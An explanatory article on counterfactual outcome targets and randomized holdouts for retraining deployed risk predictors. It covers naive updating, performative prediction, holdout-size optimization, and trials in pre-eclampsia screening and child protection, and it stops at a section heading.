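# Randomized holdouts and counterfactual outcome targets for training deployed predictors

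## What is a counterfactual outcome target, and why would a deployed model need one?

Hospitals, banks and schools use statistical models to estimate the likelihood of events such as heart attacks, loan defaults and pupils leaving school early. Such a model is a *deployed predictor* once people or automated systems act on its estimates, and those actions can change the outcomes it estimates. This causes a problem when the model's owners retrain it, because the new records partly reflect its earlier use. One remedy is to train the model on a *counterfactual outcome target*, which is the outcome that would occur if nobody acted on the prediction. In many cases somebody did act, so the owners can't observe that outcome. They have to either arrange some cases in which they can observe it or estimate it from records of past decisions.

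In preventive medicine, for example, doctors use a score called QRISK3 to estimate a patient's risk of a dangerous blood clot from age, high blood pressure and other facts. A high score may prompt them to prescribe drugs that lower blood pressure. If the drugs work, the patient stays well, and the record shows a person with high blood pressure who didn't have a clot. A new model trained on many such records will underestimate the danger of high blood pressure. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2023) uses this example and adds that the records may not even show that anyone intervened.

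*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term *naive updating* for retraining a model, without correction, on outcomes that its own earlier predictions influenced. The paper illustrates the problem with influenza. Risk assessments in an unvaccinated population justify mass vaccination, a later assessment finds little influenza, and a careless reader infers that vaccination can stop. Formally, the original model estimates the risk of an event given a person's features. Its successor estimates the risk given those features and given that someone has computed the original score and shown it to people who can intervene. Once the successor replaces the original, nobody computes the original score any more, so the new estimate describes conditions that no longer hold.

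### Two outcomes for every case

Statisticians describe the problem with *potential outcomes*. Each case has one potential outcome for each possible decision. If the decision is whether to treat a patient, write Y¹ for the patient's outcome with treatment and Y⁰ for the outcome without it. We can observe only one of them, because the doctor either treats the patient or does not. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2020) defines Y⁰ as the outcome under a baseline decision, which is often the decision not to intervene. The paper argues that a person deciding whether to intervene needs to know about this *baseline outcome*.

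A model that analysts train in the ordinary way estimates something else. Let X stand for the recorded features of a case and p for the chance that a case with those features gets treatment. If treatment among similar cases is as good as random, the average recorded outcome is

(1 − p) × E[Y⁰ | X] + p × E[Y¹ | X],

where E[ · | X] means the average among cases with features X. The ordinary model estimates this mixture. The mixture moves whenever p moves, even if the patients and the treatment stay exactly as they were, and hospitals deploy risk scores in order to move p. As Coston and colleagues point out, the ordinary model will underestimate baseline risk for the cases that responded well to past interventions.

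The mixture can mislead before any model is in use. *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* (Zezulka and Genin, 2025) recounts a Pittsburgh study in which a history of asthma lowered the predicted risk of dying from pneumonia. The predicted risk was lower because hospitals had been sending asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which kept them alive. If doctors had used the model to send low-risk patients home, asthmatic patients would have lost the care they needed.

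The average outcome of untreated patients doesn't generally estimate the average Y⁰ for all patients, because doctors chose whom to leave untreated and may have picked patients who looked healthier in ways the record omits. Random assignment solves this problem. If a coin toss decides who is treated, the two groups differ only in the treatment and in chance differences that shrink as the groups grow, so the untreated group's average outcome estimates the average Y⁰ for all patients. In some settings, one of the potential outcomes is never recorded. For example, a bank never sees whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Researchers use the term *selective labels* for data in which outcomes appear only for cases that received one of the possible decisions.

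### Predictions that alter their own data

*Performative prediction* is prediction that changes the distribution of the data it is about. Perdomo and colleagues introduced the idea to machine learning in 2020. They took the word "performative" from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance such as "I apologize" carries out an act instead of describing one. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the work since then, gives the example of a navigation system that recommends the fastest road to a crowd leaving a concert. The crowd follows the recommendation and jams the road.

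The theory treats deployment as a map from a model to the distribution of data that the world produces once that model is in use. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining it on the data it brought about returns the same model. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower error when each is evaluated on the data it brings about. In general, neither property implies the other. The theory also covers people who change their own features to get a favorable prediction, such as loan applicants who alter their payment patterns. Counterfactual outcome targets address a narrower mechanism, in which a decision affects the outcome and the outcome goes back into training. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls this an outcome feedback loop.

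Stability sounds like what an owner would want. A small example from Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggests otherwise. Take a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it, and let doctors treat more readily the higher the score. To make the arithmetic exact, assume that the chance of treatment simply equals the score, s. The share of such patients who then have the event is

0.5 × (1 − s) + 0.1 × s = 0.5 − 0.4s,

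and naive updating makes this share the next score.

| Round | Score in use | Share of patients treated | Events observed, which become the next score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| 2 | 30% | 30% | 38% |
| 3 | 38% | 38% | 34.8% |
| 4 | 34.8% | 34.8% | 36.1% |
| Limit | 35.7% | 35.7% | 35.7% |

Each round of retraining moves the score to the opposite side of 36% and leaves it 40% as far away as before, so it soon settles at 36%. Further retraining then changes nothing, and every routine check passes. Among patients with a score of 36%, 36% have the event.

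The stable score still understates untreated risk by 14 percentage points, and more patients have the event as a result. With the original score of 50%, doctors treated half of these patients and 300 in every 1,000 had the event. With the stable score, they treat 36% and 357 in every 1,000 have it. The score also ranks patients in the wrong order for treatment. Someone with an untreated risk of 40% whom the treatment cannot help keeps a score of 40% through every round of retraining, and so ranks above a patient with an untreated risk of 50% whom it would help a great deal, because that patient's score has fallen to 36%.

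Performative optimality does not recover the risk without treatment either. The performatively optimal score has the smallest squared error on the outcomes that it induces, and in this example it is about 39%. Both criteria compare a prediction with the outcome that follows it, and neither refers to what would have happened without treatment.

The score settles only because doctors respond mildly. Suppose the hospital instead treats everyone above 40% and nobody below. A score of 50% then leads to treatment for all and an event rate of 10%, while a score of 10% leads to treatment for none and an event rate of 50%, so the model alternates between the two forever. Liley and colleagues proved that, for smooth responses, the scores end up oscillating between two values if, at the balance point, a rise in the current score lowers the next one by at least as much, unless the scores start exactly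 at that point. They also showed that when the scores do converge, the limit generally fails to minimize adverse events for a given budget of interventions. Finally, they showed that a better fitting method can have worse measured performance than the one it replaces, so an organization may reject a real improvement.

Still, Liley and colleagues note that people trust a model more when its outputs are stable, and that naive updating does no harm when nobody acts on the score, for example when surgeons use it only to tell patients their prospects. An owner who wants to forecast what will happen, including everyone's reactions, may reasonably aim for a stable model. Zezulka and Genin object that a caseworker or a doctor wants to know what their decision would change, which they cannot learn from a prediction that already takes the decision into account.

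### Self-defeating and self-fulfilling predictions

A prediction is *self-defeating* when acting on it makes the predicted outcome less likely. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns when ward patients with sepsis are likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure in the next six hours. Clinicians respond to a warning with fluids and hydrocortisone, which prevent the drop in pressure. When the hospital later compares predictions with outcomes, the model seems to overestimate the risk. This apparent error grows as the treatment becomes more effective, and the hospital may withdraw a warning system that was saving lives.

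A prediction is *self-fulfilling* when acting on it makes the predicted outcome more likely. In a hypothetical example from the same authors, a model helps decide who receives ECMO, a scarce and risky therapy in which a machine oxygenates the blood outside the body. The hospital offers it only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. The model predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they do not receive ECMO and die. After retraining, the model predicts 0% for such patients. Improvements in ECMO that might have saved some of them would never show up in the data. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) discusses a familiar clinical example of the same mechanism, in which doctors predict a poor outcome for a coma patient and withdraw life support because of that prediction. The patient dies,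 and nobody can find out whether the prediction was right.

When a score triggers the withholding of care, as in the ECMO case, the useful counterfactual is whether the patient would survive with that care. "No treatment" is therefore not always the right baseline, and the designer has to specify which decision the reader of the score needs for comparison.

Zezulka and Genin consider self-fulfilling predictions of high risk more insidious than self-defeating ones, which at least produce a visible error. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) worked out when the harm goes unnoticed. Their hypothetical clinic wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer and decides to keep it for those with the best predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse prognosis,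 so they lose the therapy, even though theirs are the tumours that respond to radiation.

In an invented example, half the patients have slow-growing tumours and a 60% chance of surviving six months with or without radiotherapy. The other half have fast-growing tumours and a 40% chance with radiotherapy or 20% without. Hospitals commonly judge such models by the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen non-survivor, with ties counting half. When everyone received radiotherapy, the AUC was 0.60. After the clinic adopts the model, survival in the fast-growing group halves to 20%, and the AUC rises to 0.71 because the two groups' survival rates now differ more.

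In an experiment on simulated data, van Amsterdam and colleagues varied the size of the treatment effect and how much it differed between groups. They found harmful self-fulfilling models without using extreme settings, and some of these models had an AUC that rose by more than 0.1 after deployment. The setup is simple, with one yes-or-no feature and a past policy of treating everyone or no one, so the experiment shows that such models are possible but gives little evidence of how common they are. For the same setup, they also proved that a model that is calibrated (events happen at the predicted rate) both on historical data and after deployment is useless for deciding on treatment, because either the treatment policy did not change or it changed only where treatment has no effect. Consistent with this result, the original score that gave the patient 50% lost its calibration as soon as doctors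 used it, because treatment lowered the observed rate to 30%.

A counterfactual target alone would not have saved the radiotherapy patients. A model of survival without radiotherapy (Y⁰) would predict 60% for slow-growing tumours and 20% for fast-growing ones, so a clinic that reserves treatment for patients with the best prognosis would still wrongly exclude those with fast-growing tumours. A clinic can use Y⁰ to identify who is in danger, but it needs the outcome under both decisions to identify who would benefit. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore recommend models that predict the outcome under each treatment or predict the treatment effect directly.

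### How large the damage can be

Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated the effect of deployment on records of 130,000 critical care admissions, and published the results in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2023. The admissions came from two hospital systems, Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, according to the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*. The team ran three scenarios:

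- A hospital deploys a model that predicts death, then retrains it on the records that follow.
- A hospital deploys a model that predicts acute kidney injury, then builds a new model of mortality from the records that follow.
- A hospital runs a kidney injury model and a mortality model at the same time.

ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that the mortality model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after a single retraining. Specificity is the share of patients without the event whom the model correctly leaves unflagged, so the loss means more false alarms. The mortality model that followed the kidney model lost 8% to 15%. When both ran together, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

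These ranges are wide and depend on a simulated response by clinicians, so they can't be used to estimate the loss at a particular hospital. The kidney scenarios matter more for practice than the exact figures. A hospital can spoil the training data for a mortality model without ever deploying one, if it uses another model to prevent kidney injuries that would have led to deaths. Vaid recommended that health systems track which patients a model's predictions have affected.

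A simulation outside medicine shows the opposite sign. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) models a recommender system in which a positive decision raises the probability of a positive outcome by 20% and a negative decision lowers it by the same amount. The model starts out unbiased, but with repeated retraining its error drifts away from zero and stabilizes after about 10,000 steps, at roughly +0.2 for one group of users and −0.2 for the other. This corresponds to people who keep receiving a kind of content because they once clicked on it, whether or not it interests them.

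### Three targets that are easy to confuse

"What would have happened without the prediction" can mean several things, and each can give a different risk. Suppose that clinicians in a hospital with no score use their own judgement to treat a quarter of patients like the earlier one, whose risk is 50% untreated and 10% treated. Suppose also that clinicians who have grown used to a score treat only a tenth of such patients when it is unavailable.

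| Target | Risk in the example | Data collection that yields it |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline outcome (Y⁰): nobody treats the patient | 50% | Random override of decisions in some cases, or logged decisions with suitable corrections |
| Ordinary practice: clinicians decide without a score | 40% | A randomized holdout set, if clinicians treat held-out patients as they would without any score |
| Answer never read: the prediction exists, but nobody sees it | 46% | Random erasure of some answers |
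| For comparison, the stable result of naive updating | 36% | Routine records, with no correction |

The *baseline outcome* is the outcome under one fixed decision, such as no treatment. To observe it in an unbiased sample, a hospital has to leave randomly chosen patients untreated, whatever the score or the clinician would have advised. For a lender, the fixed decision is to grant the loan, so the lender learns about repayment by approving some applicants at random. Where overriding the usual decision would be dangerous or unlawful, analysts use *logged decisions*, which are records of past cases, the decisions taken and the outcomes that followed. They then need assumptions about why each case received the decision it did.

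The *ordinary practice* target is the outcome a patient would have if clinicians gave their usual care without the score. A hospital can measure it with a *holdout set*, a randomly chosen group for whom it produces or shows no prediction. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues choose this target deliberately because they want the risk under standard care, so that a doctor can decide whether to do more. Their example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a disorder of high blood pressure in pregnancy, where aspirin lowers the risk. Clinicians would still give aspirin to women in the holdout according to best practice, but without using the score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues concede that the original score may already partly reflect such treatment, since some women in its training data may have taken aspirin because someone was worried about them.

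*Invited Commentary* (Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia, 2021) calls this *treatment drop-in*, meaning that people in the development data start treatment after the prediction and before the outcome. It matters because doctors tend to read a risk score as the risk without treatment. Suppose a guideline recommends treatment for anyone whose untreated risk exceeds 45%. A model trained on a flawless holdout gives the example patient 40%, so the patient misses a treatment that the guideline intended. The 40% is correct as a risk that allows for treatment started later, but the guideline's threshold applies to untreated risk, which for this patient is above 45%.

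The *never-read* target comes from work on oracles, AI systems whose only permitted action is to answer questions. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes scoring an oracle only after an *erasure*, a random event that hides its answer from everyone. The target is the expected value of the predicted quantity given that the answer was erased. It includes the effects of whatever people do when an expected answer fails to arrive, so it can differ from what would happen in a place that never had the system. A holdout has the same gap if clinicians have come to rely on the score, because their treatment of held-out patients is then no longer ordinary practice. The gap may be small for a score that affects one patient's care, but it grows when the question concerns a public matter such as a company's profit, where many people might have read the answer and acted on it.

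Records that only resemble these data do not yield the same targets. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues warn against updating a model on patients who received a score and then went untreated. The score influenced which patients went untreated, so they are not a random sample. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests searching large data sets for decisions that people made without access to AI predictions, or for patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prognosis. The model has less influence on such cases, but a doctor who treats a patient despite a poor prognosis has usually seen some reason for hope that the record may not include.

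## How does a randomized holdout work, and how large should it be?

To measure the ordinary-practice target, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues describe a routine that a model's owner can repeat for as long as the model is in use:

1. The owner trains a first score on records from before anyone used a score.
2. In the next period, which may last a year or five years, clinicians use this score for everyone except n people whom the owner picks at random. Nobody computes a score for those n people, and they receive the care they would have had if the score did not exist.
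3. At the end of the period, the owner trains a new score on the features and outcomes of the n held-out people and of nobody else.
4. The new score replaces the old one for everyone except a fresh random group, and the cycle repeats.

The owner picks the held-out people late in each period because true risks drift over time, and the new score should describe people as they will be when clinicians use it. But the held-out people's outcomes must be known before the update, and for a complication of pregnancy that takes months.

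### Why scored but untreated patients are no substitute

Let f(x) be the chance of the event for a person with features x when no score is in use, and let g(x) be the chance when clinicians have a score and act on it. Naive updating fits the new model to g, while a holdout lets the owner fit it to f. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that data on g alone do not determine f, because many versions of f are consistent with the same records.

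Patients who received a score and then went untreated can't replace a randomized holdout, because doctors may have decided whom to treat using information missing from the record. Suppose 1,000 women have identical records, but half of them have a warning sign that a doctor can see and the record omits. Without treatment, the women with the sign have a risk of 8% and the others 2%. A drug halves the risk. When no score exists, doctors treat half of the women with the sign and none of the others, so f is 4%. When doctors see a high score, they look more closely and treat every woman with the sign. The untreated women are then those without the sign, whose risk is 2%. A model trained on them would predict 2% for all 1,000 women, although f is 4% and their average risk would be 5% if nobody were treated.

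Adding the treatment to the model as a recorded feature doesn't solve this, because the warning sign still separates treated from untreated women. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept one kind of natural holdout, patients whose doctors happen not to use the score. It works only if those doctors and their patients are typical.

### Balancing two costs

People in the holdout lose whatever good the score would have done them. If the holdout is too small, everyone else gets a poor score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues add up the two costs:

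L(n) = k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n).

N is the number of people in a period, and n is the number held out. The average loss is k₁ for a held-out person and k₂(n) for a person whose clinician uses a score trained on n people, where loss is anything the owner wants to minimize, such as the number of adverse events. At the best holdout size, the benefit lost by holding out one more person equals the benefit everyone else gains from that person's data.

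A holdout has exactly one best size if four conditions hold. First, the harm to a held-out person does not depend on how many others are held out. Second, training on more people always improves the score. Third, each additional person improves it less than the one before. Fourth, using a score trained on very few people is worse than using no score, while using one trained on enough people is better.

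For example, let N = 100,000 and k₂(n) = 50k₁/n, where k₁ and k₂ are both measured as the excess over a perfect score. Setting the derivative of L to zero gives n = √(50N), or about 2,236. In the table, k₁ is one extra event per 100 people.

| People held out | Extra events among them | Extra events among everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 999.5 | 1,000 |
| 500 | 5 | 99.5 | 104.5 |
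| 2,236 | 22.4 | 21.9 | 44.2 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 4.5 | 104.5 |
| 100,000 (nobody has a score) | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

A holdout of 500, which is 1,736 people too small, and one of 10,000, which is 7,764 too large, both cost more than twice as much as the best size of 2,236. Because the larger holdout misses by so many more people for a similar penalty, an owner who is unsure should choose the larger number, as Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues advise. The best size grows with the square root of the population. With 10 million people it would be about 22,400, or 0.2% of the population, compared with 2.2% in this example.

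The example also shows when to update the score. Having no score leads to 1,000 extra events and the best holdout leads to 44, so the holdout is worthwhile once the old score has lost more than about 4% of its benefit. In a population of 2,000, the best holdout is 316 people and the threshold rises to 29%. A small hospital may therefore do better to keep an ageing score or share a holdout with other hospitals.

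A more accurate kind of model can need a larger holdout. In *Simulated example*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2025) compared logistic regression and random forests on 5,000 simulated patients. When the true risk depended on interactions between features, the random forest had the lower cost at every holdout size, but its best holdout was larger. The best size depends on how fast the model is still improving with extra data, and the forest was still improving.

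### How the cost grows with the population

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also prove how the total cost grows as N, now the number of people per year, becomes large. Their theorems rest on these assumptions:

- The true risks drift by a meaningful amount, but gradually and unpredictably. The mix of people also changes gradually.
- The mean squared error of a score trained on n people shrinks in proportion to 1/n.
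- A perfect score would prevent some events, and the excess cost of an imperfect one is proportional to its mean squared error.
- People arrive at a steady average rate.

If the owner can choose both the size of the holdout and how often to update, they can keep the total cost from growing faster than N^(2/3). The proof adds up three main costs for an owner who holds out N^a people at each update and makes N^b updates a year.

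| Source of cost | How it arises | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld scores | Number of updates × people held out each time | N^(a+b) |
| Too little training data | N people × an error proportional to 1/n | N^(1−a) |
| Drift since the last update | N people × the time between updates | N^(1−b) |

Holding out more people lowers the second term and updating more often lowers the third, but both raise the first. When a and b both equal 1/3, all three terms grow as N^(2/3). Ignoring constants, an owner with a million people a year would hold out 100 people 100 times a year, and each term would equal 10,000. The proof includes a fourth term for drift while the owner is recruiting the holdout, but it grows more slowly.

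The exponent is an upper limit, and the proof overestimates the error from drift. If risks change at a bounded speed, drift adds to the squared error in proportion to the square of the time between updates, but the proof uses a bound proportional to the time itself. Using the square changes the third entry to N^(1−2b). Balancing the entries then lowers the exponent to 3/5, with N^(2/5) people held out at each of N^(1/5) updates.

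Few hospitals could update a score 100 times a year. If the interval between updates is fixed, the best holdout size grows as √N, while the total loss grows in proportion to N because drift between updates affects everyone. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues compare this with a hypothetical procedure that follows the same schedule and includes data on outcomes under ordinary practice without withholding any scores. As N grows, the ratio of the two losses approaches 1, so the loss from the holdout itself becomes a negligible share of the total.

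### Never updating and naive updating

Under the same assumptions, and with short enough intervals, never updating and naive updating both cause a loss of at least a fixed amount per person, however large the population is. Never updating causes a loss because the score becomes less accurate as risks drift. If risks don't drift, never updating is the best policy, but naive updating still does harm.

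The proof for naive updating covers two consecutive periods. If the first score is accurate, clinicians use it to prevent many events, so the recorded outcomes differ greatly from f and the next score is wrong. An inaccurate first score harms people immediately, so no level of accuracy avoids harm in both periods.

Some of the same researchers had to update a score that predicts emergency hospital admissions for most people in Scotland, and they had no holdout. They gave each patient the higher of the old score and a naively refitted one. This protects against underestimates, but the overestimates would build up with each further update, and Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues consider the method untenable in the longer term.

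In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) find a similar conflict between changing the world and learning from it. They derive an upper bound on how much worse a retrained model can be than the best available model on the whole population, if m of the n people in its training sample change in response to predictions. The bound contains a term that grows with m/n, so collecting more data can't bring the bound to zero unless the share of people who react also shrinks to zero.

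Rodemann and colleagues illustrate this with German records of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012. Within two weeks, at least one recorded feature had changed for 1,816 of them, or 3%. Treating those changes as reactions to a prediction, they calculate with 95% confidence that a retrained model's log loss in the population exceeds its log loss on the training data by at most 0.30. For comparison, a model that gives everyone a 50% chance has a log loss of 0.69. Sampling error accounts for 0.01 of the bound, and the 3% whose records changed account for 0.29. The bound is a worst case, so the gap for a real model could be much smaller.

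In a holdout, nobody in the training sample reacts to a prediction, so m is zero and the term disappears. Rodemann and colleagues instead recommend keeping the model trained before anyone reacted, because it has the tightest bound. That makes sense if the world changes only in response to predictions. If risks also change for other reasons, the original model becomes outdated, and its owner needs a new sample unaffected by predictions.

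### Where the assumptions may fail

The assumption about the learning rate is the least realistic. A logistic regression that leaves out an important interaction never reaches zero error, however many people the owner holds out. The total cost then grows in proportion to N even with a holdout, although Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues expect it to stay closer to the ideal than the alternatives do. The exponent also depends on the assumed link between error and cost. If harm rises in proportion to the typical error rather than its square, their more general result gives 4/5 instead of 2/3.

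Clinicians who have seen hundreds of scores may also learn which patients tend to get high ones and treat held-out patients accordingly, even though those patients have no score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest assigning whole groups of clinicians either to use the score or to work without it. This fails if clinicians keep habits they learned from the score after switching to the group without it. Another option is to give held-out patients a rough score based on expert opinion, without telling clinicians which kind of score they are seeing.

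A sudden change breaks the assumption of gradual drift, so scores trained before it cannot be relied on. The owner can still start again with a holdout taken afterward. If it is unacceptable for even one person to go without a score, k₁ is effectively infinite and the owner cannot use the method.

### The pre-eclampsia score

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues apply the method to ASPRE, a pre-eclampsia risk score that clinicians use early in pregnancy. They assume a population of 5 million with 80,000 new pregnancies a year and an update every five years, so N is 400,000 pregnancies between updates. They also assume that clinicians give aspirin to the 10% of women who seem most at risk, and that aspirin reduces their risk by 63%.

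To find the best size, the owner has to know k₂(n) for scores that don't exist yet. The paper offers two algorithms that estimate the cost at a few values of n and then choose the most informative value to try next.

- The *parametric* algorithm assumes that k₂(n) follows a power law, an⁻ᵇ + c, and fits a, b and c. It picks the next n that should most narrow the confidence interval for the best size.
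- The *emulation* algorithm fits a flexible curve, a Gaussian process, to the total cost and keeps track of how uncertain the curve is at each point. It tries the n with the largest expected improvement and stops when that improvement is too small to matter.

The parametric algorithm gives more stable estimates when the power law holds. In a test where the score got temporarily worse as data were added, the total cost had two low points, and this algorithm's estimate fell between them, far from the best size. The emulation algorithm found both low points. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues therefore suggest running both algorithms and using the emulation result if they disagree. The R package *OptHoldoutSize*, by Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, provides tools for the calculation.

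| | Parametric | Emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Best holdout | 12,684 women | 13,313 women |
| Range | 10,811 to 14,556 (90% confidence interval) | 9,210 to 17,619 (sizes with more than a 10% chance of costing less than the estimated minimum) |
| Expected cases in five years | 8,177 | 8,164 |

In the parametric version, a held-out woman has a 2.35% risk of pre-eclampsia and a woman who gets a score has a 2.03% risk, so the holdout leads to about 41 extra cases. The average risk across both groups is 2.04%. In the text of their 2025 article in the *Annals of Applied Statistics*, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues recommend holding out about 12,000 women, but the abstract gives about 10,000.

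The confidence interval understates the uncertainty. The original ASPRE data are not public, so the team estimated the learning curve from synthetic data built to resemble them. The two risks also come from different studies. The 2.35% risk without a score comes from a study in which 2.7% of women developed pre-eclampsia, and the 2.03% risk with one comes from a study in which 2.5% did. Part of the gap therefore reflects differences between the women studied rather than the value of the score. If both calculations use the lower rate, the risk without a score is about 2.15%, and the gap shrinks from 0.32 to 0.12 percentage points. Being held out then adds only about a third as much risk for each woman, so the best holdout is larger than 12,684.

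### Modelling the treatment instead

An owner can also try to estimate untreated risk without withholding any scores. If trials have measured how much a treatment lowers risk, an analyst can fix that effect in the model and then calculate each patient's risk without the treatment (the baseline outcome, Y⁰) and with it, neither of which a holdout provides.

In *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used the records of 4 million people in the UK to build models of this kind that predict the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. One example is Jane, an imaginary 65-year-old with type 2 diabetes and a systolic blood pressure of 140. She starts taking blood pressure drugs and returns three months later with a reading of 120.

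| Model | Visit | Risk with drugs | Risk without drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prediction model | First | 17.68% | 15.32% |
| Drug effect fixed from trials | First | 12.79% | 17.25% |
| Drug effect fixed from trials | Second | 11.05% | 14.96% |
| Drug effect fixed, pressure before treatment used | Both | 13.01% | 17.54% |

The ordinary model makes the drugs look harmful, probably because doctors prescribe them to people who are already at higher risk. Setting the drugs' effect to the value found in trials corrects this at the first visit. But at the second visit, the model counts the benefit twice, once for the drugs and once for the lower blood pressure they caused. Sperrin and colleagues solve this by always using the blood pressure from before treatment. That reading was missing for more than a third of the people already on the drugs, so the team had to estimate it.

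The method depends on treatment effects from other studies. These effects must hold for the new population and should be estimated with the same predictors as the model, but published trials usually report an average effect. The treatment must also be recorded. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues object that a doctor may respond to a high score by seeing the patient more often or ordering tests sooner, and that these responses are hard to record.

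Testing whether the answers are right is also hard. Nobody observes Jane's untreated outcome once she takes the drugs, so Sperrin and colleagues constructed the missing outcomes using the same drug effects they had built into the models. Good results in that test therefore don't show that the effects are correct. Sperrin and colleagues also tried a check that didn't rely on those effects, by reweighting patients who stayed on one course of treatment. One of the models seemed miscalibrated in this check, but the check was unreliable because a few patients had most of the weight and the estimated treatment effects had the wrong sign.

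Randomly withholding the score from some patients would be a better test. The two groups would differ only by chance and in the care the score prompts. If that care consists of recorded treatments, the treatment effects in the model should account for the difference in outcomes between the groups.

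## What do people lose when the prediction is withheld?

Child protection agencies, courts and a bank have run trials in which staff saw a risk score for some randomly chosen cases and not for others. The difference in outcomes between the two groups measures what a person loses by being in a holdout set. Staff who learn from the scores may also handle the cases without scores differently, which narrows the difference, but the same happens in a real holdout.

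### Injuries to children

US child protection agencies receive about four million reports of alleged abuse or neglect a year, and social workers have only minutes to decide which families to investigate. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) report a trial they ran in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022, covering 4,681 children. Teams of about six social workers met on weekday mornings to review new reports. For a random group of households, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for each child. The score predicted whether the agency would place the child in foster care within two years, based mainly on the family's past contact with child protection. For the other households, the screen showed no score. The teams were free to ignore the score, but they wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases where they had it.

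Each household stayed in the same group throughout the trial. The average child was the subject of 2.2 reports, so if a computer had reassigned households at random at every report, many children without a score would soon have received one. Their later outcomes would then no longer have shown what happens without a score. The drawback of fixed groups is that the same children go without a score every time.

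Grimon and Mills linked the children to hospital records from the whole state. Having the score did not change how many families the teams investigated, which was about 30% of reports. But it did reduce hospital admissions of the kinds that researchers associate with maltreatment. The estimate for injuries changed between versions of the paper:

| | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
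| Children in the analysis | 3,431 | 4,681 |
| Injury admissions per child, score hidden | 0.210 | 0.166 |
| Change when teams had the score | −0.060 (29% fewer) | −0.034 (21% fewer) |
| Standard error | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Extra admissions if 1,000 children are held out | 60 | 34 |
| 95% interval for the extra admissions | 13 to 107 | −3 to 71 |

The change seems to come mainly from which children the analysis includes. The hospital records ended in June 2022, so they cover about 20 months for a child reported at the start of the trial and only three for a child reported at the end. Children with so little follow-up have few admissions in either group, which dilutes the effect. When the later version includes only children from the trial's first year, the effect on a combined index of harm is 0.062 standard deviations, almost the same as the 0.061 in the earlier version. Grimon and Mills had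 not registered that restriction before the trial, so they now report results for all the children.

The last two rows of the table apply these results to a holdout of 1,000 children. The best estimate from the full sample is 34 extra injury admissions, with an interval from 3 fewer to 71 more. The fact that the interval includes zero isn't enough reason for an agency to plan on zero. The combined index, which covers six kinds of admission, also improved by 0.050 standard deviations (p = 0.046) when teams had the score. The share of children with the worst 1% of index values fell by 0.88 percentage points. By that measure, a holdout of 1,000 would add about 9 children to the worst group, with an interval of 3 to 15. The typical child in that group had an urgent hospital visit every three months. But Grimon and Mills did not register this analysis in advance either, so it is weaker evidence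 than the narrow interval suggests.

The agency would get a modest benefit in return. The trial took in about 3,300 children a year, so a holdout of 1,000 would be about 30% of a year's intake. About 2% of the children in the trial went into foster care, the event the score predicts, so the holdout would contain about 20 cases. The developers built the original score from roughly 500,000 records and several hundred features. A single county could hardly retrain such a model on its own holdout and would have to pool its data with other counties.

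### Which children would lose most

When the teams had the score, they seem to have chosen better among children with similar scores. They did not investigate more of the children with high scores. Among children the teams decided not to investigate, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the teams had the score. Among those they did investigate, investigators found injuries in 6% of cases without the score and about five percentage points more with it. Grimon and Mills think teams with the score didn't have to piece together a family's history, which left more time for the new allegation. The meeting notes fit this explanation, because teams with the score wrote more about siblings, custody and the timing of events.

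Almost all the benefit came from difficult cases. The score made no difference to later harm when the notes showed no uncertainty, but harm was about 0.10 standard deviations lower with the score when they did. For children with a recent hospital visit linked to maltreatment, it was 0.31 standard deviations lower. A holdout could therefore include fewer of the children who stand to lose most and give each of them more weight in training, provided the agency records every child's chance of selection.

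*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a second trial, which covered 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which cases need closer attention. In this trial, supervisors who had the score did arrange more foster placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and they changed little for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell. In such a system, the children at highest predicted risk lose the most when the score is withheld. But fewer reports are weaker evidence of safety than fewer hospital admissions, because a child in foster care no longer lives in the home that prompted the reports.

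### When staff set the score aside

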